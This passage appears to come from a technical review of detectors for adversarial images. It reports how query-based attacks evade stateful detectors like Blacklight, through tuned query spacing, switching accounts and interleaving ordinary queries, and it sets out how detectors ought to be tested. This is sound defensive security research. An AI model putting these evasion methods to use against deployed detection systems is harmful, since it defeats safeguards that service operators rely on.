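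The table shows results for 100 CIFAR-10 images protected by Blacklight, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 100,000 queries. The last column averages only the successful attacks.

| Attack | Service returns | Goal | Success, standard | Success, query blinding | Success, OARS | Queries, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Targeted | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | Scores | Untargeted | 0% | 33% | 93% | 218 |
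| HSJA | Label | Targeted | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | Label | Targeted | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 1% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

The standard attacks might have done better if Feng and colleagues had not stopped each one at its first rejected query. SurFree, a random search that estimates no gradient, reached a 79% success rate when it only replaced rejected queries. NES, HSJA and QEBA stayed at 0% until OARS also tuned the spacing between queries.

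A rough calculation suggests why a little more spacing is enough. If noise moves every value by 0.25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about the default for NES, about 90% of Blacklight's segments stay the same after rounding, so about 45 of the 50 hashes match. If the noise moves every value by 2 steps, well within the perturbation budget of nearly 13, 4% to 5% of the values cross a rounding boundary. A segment keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values crosses, which happens about 40% of the time, so about 20 hashes match and the query passes.

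Adjusting Blacklight helped little. A stricter threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, another stateful detector, left success rates between 63% and 95%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of stateful detectors, which make the trade-off with false positives explicit.

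Attackers can beat the 2019 detector without OARS because it keeps a separate history for each account. They get about 50 answers from each account, and newer attacks need far fewer answers than older ones. Feng and colleagues ran the six attacks in their standard form, switching accounts when needed, and succeeded at least 98% of the time with 2 to 21 accounts.

An attacker can also exploit a detector's limited memory. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes inserting ordinary images between the attack queries. When more than 35 rounds of ordinary queries separated the attack queries, the attack evaded a detector like Blacklight almost every time. The attacker must send extra queries and correctly guess how many queries the detector stores.

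### Does evasion now require visible noise?

Later detectors use more than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a query with one earlier query at a time produces false alarms and leaves the detector open to adaptive attacks. Security cameras are one source of false alarms, because successive pictures from a fixed camera are nearly identical. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 sequences of such pictures for each of two classifiers, and it flagged all 100 for one classifier and 96 for the other.

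Their own detector has two phases. The first looks for similar queries much as Blacklight does, but rounds pixel values more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds randomness to the rounding. The second checks how the classifier's confidence changes over a group of similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence values should be correlated over time, whereas those from a fixed camera should mostly fluctuate at random. The detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences. A camera filming something that approaches slowly might cause false alarms, because the confidence would have a real trend.

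Lee and colleagues also claim that OARS can evade their detector only by adding so much noise that the attack becomes pointless. In their test, OARS needed about twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries.

The test is too weak to support the claim. It used 20 images from each of two datasets and only two of the six OARS attacks, HSJA and Boundary. On CIFAR-10, both attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had beaten it with them 82% and 98% of the time. The classifiers and settings differed, but because these attacks failed against a detector already known to be weak, their failure against the new one is little evidence that it is strong. The ImageNet result is more informative because the same attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time there but never beat the new detector.

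The noise they measured is also the noise in the attacker's queries, which doesn't have to appear in the final adversarial example. In the NES attack on Blacklight, the smallest noise OARS allowed was already as large as the whole perturbation budget, yet 99% of the attacks ended with an image within the budget. Large noise does make the gradient estimate less accurate, which may be enough to stop an attack.

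Lee and colleagues devised another attack on Blacklight that changes one pixel in every segment by a full rounding step, but they report no test of it on their own detector. They ran OARS against only its first phase. The second phase can clear queries that the first has flagged, so the full detector may be easier to evade than this test suggests.

Attacks have also become more efficient. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a starting direction from the image's frequency statistics without sending any queries. It then switches whole regions of the perturbation between brighter and darker, and keeps the changes that bring the decision boundary closer. The paper reports that Blacklight detected none of the queries from a randomised version. Lee and colleagues did not test this attack.

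### Attacks without a trace

A stateful detector has no related queries to compare when an attacker prepares the adversarial example elsewhere and submits it once. This happens in transfer attacks and in white-box attacks by someone who has the model's weights. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made for several other models. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success of one untargeted transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but it raised the error rate on unmodified images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

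The detector also relies on the attacker wanting a particular image misclassified. Someone who would accept any error can submit different ordinary photographs, which don't look suspicious, until one is misclassified. With a classifier that is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 attempts.

### What a higher price buys

A stateful detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so every adversarial example still exists and white-box robust accuracy is the same. It can, however, make those examples more expensive to find. Feng and colleagues estimate that Blacklight adds less than $1 to the cost of an NES attack on CIFAR-10 by raising the number of queries from 900 to about 1,500. Their largest estimated increase, about $18, is for an HSJA attack on ImageNet in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels and must make the classifier output a chosen wrong label.

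These estimates leave out failed attempts. HSJA succeeded on half of the ImageNet images, with an average of 27,620 queries. If every failure used all 100,000 queries, one success would take about 128,000 queries and cost up to $190. An attacker who can accept any wrong label would do better with SurFree, which succeeded 93% of the time with about 1,000 queries.

Estimates of how many accounts an attacker needs also go out of date when someone finds a better attack. In 2019, the best targeted attack that used only labels triggered 97 detections, so an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts. By 2023, an attacker using QEBA needed 19 accounts against the same detector, although with a somewhat looser perturbation budget.

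Whether the extra cost deters an attacker depends on what a misclassified image is worth to them. An additional $18 per image would not stop a fraudster who needs one forged document to pass, but a spammer who needs 10,000 different images would have to pay an extra $180,000. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that detection can also slow an attack enough for the provider to respond, even if the attacker would eventually succeed.

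## How a detector should be evaluated

The designers of most broken detectors had tested them, but with attacks that were too weak or measures that hid the failures. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors ended with five recommendations for better tests, none of which had been followed in most of the papers they examined. Carlini and colleagues later expanded this kind of advice into a long checklist. They warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could meet every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, which were among the strongest defences of the time, did not meet them all.

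### Fixing the claim

The tester decides what the test is for before running any attack. The owner of a spam filter wants to know about attackers who can send messages but never see the model. Someone testing a self-driving car's vision system may want to know whether any permitted change causes a failure, even one that an attacker is unlikely to make.

A detector's purpose determines its threat model, which should specify the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and whether the attacker gains anything from a rejection. If the detector judges several inputs together, the threat model should also specify how many, and what share of them the attacker controls.

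Carlini and colleagues allow designers to keep some information secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Random numbers generated afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

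An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as a break. If designers claim robustness to $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack under another norm may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

Next, the tester sets the detector's threshold using only unmodified images. A tester who looks at the attacked images first can choose whatever threshold happens to separate them from the unmodified ones.

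Yun and colleagues use a simple rule. Take $n$ clean images that played no part in building the detector, and sort their scores from lowest to highest. For a desired false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 999 images and a desired rate of 1%, $k$ is 990, so nine images score above the threshold. If later clean images come from the same source, the chance of flagging each one is at most 1%, averaged over the sets of 999 images the tester might have drawn.

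In one check, a threshold set to flag 5% of 5,000 clean images flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. When the clean images changed severely, the old threshold could flag too many. Resetting it with images from the new source brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A detector therefore needs a new threshold when it is used with a new camera or group of users.

Carlini and colleagues add that some systems may reject adversarial images but must still classify images with ordinary noise. For these systems, the tester should also measure how often the detector flags noisy images that nobody has attacked.

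### How many alarms are real

The right false positive rate depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary images. Staff who check every flagged image will look at about 106 for each attack they find.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch the same 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500. Setting a rate that low with the threshold rule above requires at least 10,500 clean images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. A stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

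The same detector would be very useful if attacks were common. If 100,000 of the million images were adversarial, it would catch 95,000 of them and raise 9,000 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

### Why the area under the curve misleads

Carlini and Wagner point out that very different detectors can have the same accuracy. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack but flag 80% of clean images. They ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

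Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold where they will be used. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. Its AUC is 90%, and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. Suppose a second detector scores 10% of clean images above every attack and the rest below every attack. Its AUC is also 90%, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches no attacks, because only clean images score above the threshold.

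In general, an AUC of $A$ guarantees a true positive rate at false positive rate $f$ of only

$$1 - \frac{1-A}{f},$$

or zero if this is negative. At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUC of 99.9% guarantees that the detector catches 90% of attacks, and an AUC of 99% guarantees nothing.

An adaptive attacker who knows the threshold lowers the detector's score only until the image passes. The resulting images can be easy to detect at a slightly stricter threshold, but an attacker facing that threshold would have made different ones. A ROC curve drawn from one set of attacked images therefore doesn't show the worst case at every threshold. To find the worst case, the tester has to repeat the attack at the threshold for each false positive rate of interest.

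### Attacking the classifier, then the whole system

The tester then attacks the classifier alone with a strong iterative attack. This takes little compute, and if the detector misses the resulting images, it has failed and the test can end early.

A detector that catches simple attacks may still be weak. The dropout detector by Feinman and colleagues caught 96% of the adversarial digits made with two simple attacks, at a false positive rate below 1%, but an attack aimed at the detector nearly always succeeded. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, and Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making that purpose clear.

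The main test attacks the classifier and detector together, using the stated budget and assuming that the attacker knows the threshold. Since no loss or optimiser is best against every detector, the tester should try several:

- a merged function, or a weighted sum with many different weights;
- the selective and orthogonal methods;
- matching the features of a natural image from another class.

An attack should also use BPDA if the detector has rounding steps, and average over random draws if the detector uses randomness. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack usually lowers the network's confidence in the right class, while a targeted one raises its confidence in a particular wrong class, so either can succeed where the other fails. They also suggest starting from random points near the image, and cite earlier work in which at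 least ten starting points were effective.

A transfer attack and a gradient-free attack help reveal gradient masking. Good substitutes for the defended system in a transfer attack include a close copy of it, the same network without the defence, and an adversarially trained network. Images that fool several substitutes at once transfer better. The gradient-free attack has to lower the detector's score as well as change the label, because otherwise it only repeats the test on the classifier alone.

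Testers also need to validate a new attack. They can run it on a detector that others have already broken, or on one built to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new detector is not evidence that the new detector is robust.

### Checking the attack

The tester first looks for the warning signs described earlier, such as a success rate that falls as the budget grows, an attack that still fails with an unlimited budget, or images that only a black-box attack can fool. Three further checks can also reveal a faulty attack:

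- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished, and the tester should double the number again.

- If the defence is random, fix its random numbers. An attack that still fails is probably not working properly.
- Remove the defence but keep any other changes its designers made to the network. If the attack still fails, those other changes are probably interfering with it.

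The unlimited-budget check works slightly differently with a detector, because a detector can rightly reject an image that the attacker has turned grey. The tester has to raise the budget until the attacker can replace the image with an ordinary picture of another class. The detector accepts nearly all ordinary pictures, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. They advise against using fewer steps to save computation, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

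### Counting the worst result for each image

An attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if the *same* image gets a wrong label and passes the detector. The two rates alone do not determine how often this happens. If 80% of attacked images get a wrong label and 50% pass the detector, the attack may succeed on anywhere from 30% to 50% of them. The tester should report how often both happen together, at a stated false positive rate. Robust accuracy with detection is a stricter measure because it also counts mistakes and rejections on unmodified images as errors.

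A tester who runs several attacks should record, for each image, whether any of them succeeded. Suppose attack A fools the system on 500 of 1,000 images and attack B fools it on the other 500. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average and the lowest accuracy under a single attack are both 50%. But an attacker who tries both can fool the system on every image, so the system's robust accuracy is zero.

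Let $s(x,a)$ be 1 if the system handles image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. For $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a s(x,a) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(x,a).$$

The left side counts an image only if it survives every attack. It is the better estimate of robust accuracy, though still only an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues say the two sides are often very close in practice, presumably because attacks tend to fail on the same images. The tester has to compute the left side to know whether the two are close for a particular detector.

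### Baselines and code

Running the same attack on the undefended classifier confirms that the attack works and shows how much the detector adds. Comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured for them. If a defence was reported to have 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend using an adversarially trained network as a source of transfer attacks. A new detector must also be compared with such a network. If the network protects more images than an ordinary classifier with the detector, there is little reason to prefer the detector for robustness.

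Good results on MNIST are not enough either, as the failure of kernel density estimation on CIFAR-10 showed.

Finally, the designers should publish their code and the trained model they tested, ideally with a single command that runs the whole system on an image. This makes it much easier for others to find mistakes. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers that proposed new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

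### A detector that looks for sudden changes between layers

Newer detectors often come with adaptive tests, but these tests vary widely in strength. The detector by Yun and colleagues, which checks a network's layers for inconsistencies, has one of the more informative evaluations.

The detector is based on the assumption that an attack's effect grows abruptly at a few layers. Across twelve combinations of network and image dataset, the growth at some layer exceeded its normal range for 87.5% of attacked images, but for only 3.6% of images after cropping, flipping or random noise. When AutoAttack targeted only the classifier, the detector had an AUC of 99.99% on CIFAR-10.

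The weighted-sum attack left only 21% to 23% of the correctly classified images safe. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, the attack succeeded on 25% to 31%. By comparison, the network by Mądry and colleagues kept about 52% of its correctly classified images safe under their strongest attack, without rejecting any images.

Each of these figures uses one setting of the weight that balances the two goals. Counting the worst result across the three settings for each image could lower the share of safe images but not raise it.

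Tramèr's theorem can be used to check the much better result with an adversarially trained classifier, where 93% of the correctly classified images stayed safe. If the classifier labels 87% of clean images correctly, like the network by Mądry and colleagues, then 81% of all images are correctly classified and stay safe (93% of 87%). False positives could lower that figure by up to five points. The claim therefore amounts to a robust accuracy with detection of 76% to 81% at 8/255. By the theorem, this would imply that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at 4/255.

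The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at that budget. The current record holder has 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% at 8/255, and a straight line between those figures gives about 84% at 4/255. The claim passes the check, but it is still surprising because the classifier has fewer than 2 million parameters, compared with about 365 million for the record holder. Stronger attacks and repeated restarts would therefore be worth trying.

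If the results against an attack that ignores the detector were taken as worst-case results, they would fail the same check. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.05, the detector's AUC was 99.85%, so its true positive rate was at least 97% at a false positive rate of 5%. For an ordinary classifier with 93% clean accuracy, that would mean a robust accuracy with detection of at least 85%. At half the budget, about 6.4/255, the straight line gives the record holder a robust accuracy of only about 78%. The adaptive attack confirmed that the detector was much weaker than these results suggested.

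### Testing a batch instead of an image

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) revives the testing of whole batches of images, which had failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack in 2017. The detector compares a batch with 100 clean reference images, using the features in the classifier's last hidden layer. One statistic measures how widely the features spread across the batch. For the other, the detector adds random noise to each image 200 times and measures how its features respond. It combines the two statistics and sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the batch and reference images together, so that it flags about 5% of clean batches.

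The detector flagged every batch made up entirely of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255, even when the batch had only ten images. Adapting PGD to the detector lowered the detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but the detector still flagged every batch of 30 or more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method remains robust to a well-designed adaptive attack.

Their own results give reason for doubt. Their PGD attacks ran for only five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so an image starting at the centre of the permitted region could just reach its edge. An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack with 200 steps reduced detection to 44.8%, even with batches of 50. Its changes were also very small, with a mean $L_2$ size of 0.072, whereas an $L_\infty$ change of 4/255 can have an $L_2$ size of up to 0.87.

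For batches of 50 made with AutoAttack, the detector flagged 30% at a budget of 1/255 and all of them at 2/255 or more. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can also make changes of 1/255, and should whenever those are enough to fool the classifier. Perfect detection at the larger budgets therefore shows only that AutoAttack made changes that were unnecessarily easy to detect.

Attackers can also hide their images among those of ordinary users. The table shows how often the detector flagged a batch when only some of its images came from a PGD attack at 8/255.

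| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

Zhou and colleagues show that a detector needs about four times the effective sample size when the share of attacked images halves. The effective sample size is $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and a batch of $m$ images. With 100 reference images, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, so making the batch twenty times larger less than triples it. A larger reference set would also increase it.

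The service in the earlier example receives 100 attacks among a million images. If it divides the images into 20,000 batches of 50 and each attack lands in a different batch, each attack makes up 2% of its batch. The detector then flags about five of the 100 batches that contain an attack and about 995 of the 19,900 that don't, which is no better than choosing batches at random. The method is better suited to noticing many attacks at once than to stopping a single one, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor that complements detectors for single images.

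Natural changes in the images can also trigger the detector. Used separately, the two statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, instead of the intended 5%.

### Comparing an image with seventy descriptions

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with text, so they can classify an image by finding the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead compares each image with 70 more general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much the similarities change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

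On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC between 97.7% and 99.95% against the attacks it was trained on. Against attacks designed for the detector, its mean AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Four older methods did worse in the same tests, with means between 64.8% and 75.2%.

A mean AUC of 79.3% is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector would catch in use. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector with that mean AUC could catch anywhere from none to 83% of attacks on average. In another experiment, two versions of the detector had AUCs of 94.7% and 98.7% against PGD on CIFAR-10. At the same false positive rate, the first missed 26% of attacks and the second 7%.

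The adaptive attack is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the loss used to evade the detector or the number of attack steps. Publishing both would let others check whether more steps or a different loss reduce the AUC further.

High scores against attacks that ignore the detector are weak evidence that a detector would be hard to evade. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one of the three CLIP-style models, the model's confidence alone had an AUC over 99% for all five such attacks, and a higher AUC than the new detector for four of them. Yet attackers have been able to imitate ordinary confidence since at least 2016.

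### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Detectors that read a classifier's inner layers usually stop working on a new classifier, because it represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to make the detector reusable. It condenses features from several layers into short lists of numbers and trains a network to recognise attacks from the relations between those lists. For a new classifier, it keeps that network fixed and trains only the parts that convert the new features into the form the network was trained on.

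The tests covered three changes of architecture on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, with four attacks that target both the classifier and the detector. Over all the tests, the transferred detector had a higher AUC than one trained from scratch for the new classifier. Training from scratch was still competitive when there was very little data.

This suggests that transfer can save data. But an AUC pooled over several attacks does not measure how many images survive all of them at a fixed false positive rate, so it cannot establish how well either detector would protect a classifier. All three changes were between convolutional networks, so it is unknown whether the method works when the change is to a vision transformer, a common design with a different structure.

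Reusing a detector also creates a risk that should be tested separately, because an attacker who obtained the old detector would already have the reused part. A limited-knowledge test could give the attacker the old system and the new classifier, then measure how often the attacker's images evade the transferred detector.

### A verifier with a fixed rejection rate

*Learning to Verify* gives results that are easier to interpret because it measures how many attacked images the system accepts when it rejects about 5% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system accepts 57% of attacked images, as reported earlier, so its robust accuracy with detection is at most about 43%, even before subtracting errors on clean images.

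If that attack and the two others with similar acceptance rates fooled the system on the same images, their combined success rate would be about 57%, but if they succeeded on different images, it could be as high as 100%. Counting each image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeded on it would give the actual figure. A useful next attack would match the features of a natural image instead of optimising another version of the same loss.

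### Comparing detectors with one another

Aldahdooh and colleagues' 2021 review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, compared eight detectors on four image collections. It predates all the detectors just described. Running the same attacks on every detector makes the results easy to compare, but finding a detector's worst-case performance requires an attack designed for it. A ranking based on such attacks partly reflects how much work the testers put into each attack.

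Rankings can also change with the attack and the budget, so comparing detectors at a single budget can be misleading. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, an earlier detector called BEYOND had an AUC of about 99% on CIFAR-10 against every attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Under the orthogonal attack, with a false positive rate of 5%, BEYOND kept 88% of images safe at a budget of 0.01, compared with 75% for their own detector. At the larger budget of 8/255, BEYOND kept 14% safe and theirs kept 34%.

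Most of the recent comparisons were also run by the designers of one of the detectors being compared. Yun and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far all report that their own method did best in most of their adaptive comparisons. These results may be right, but designers know their own detector best and can tune it more carefully than its rivals. Evidence would be much stronger from an independent team that designed a separate attack for each detector and spent similar effort on all of them.
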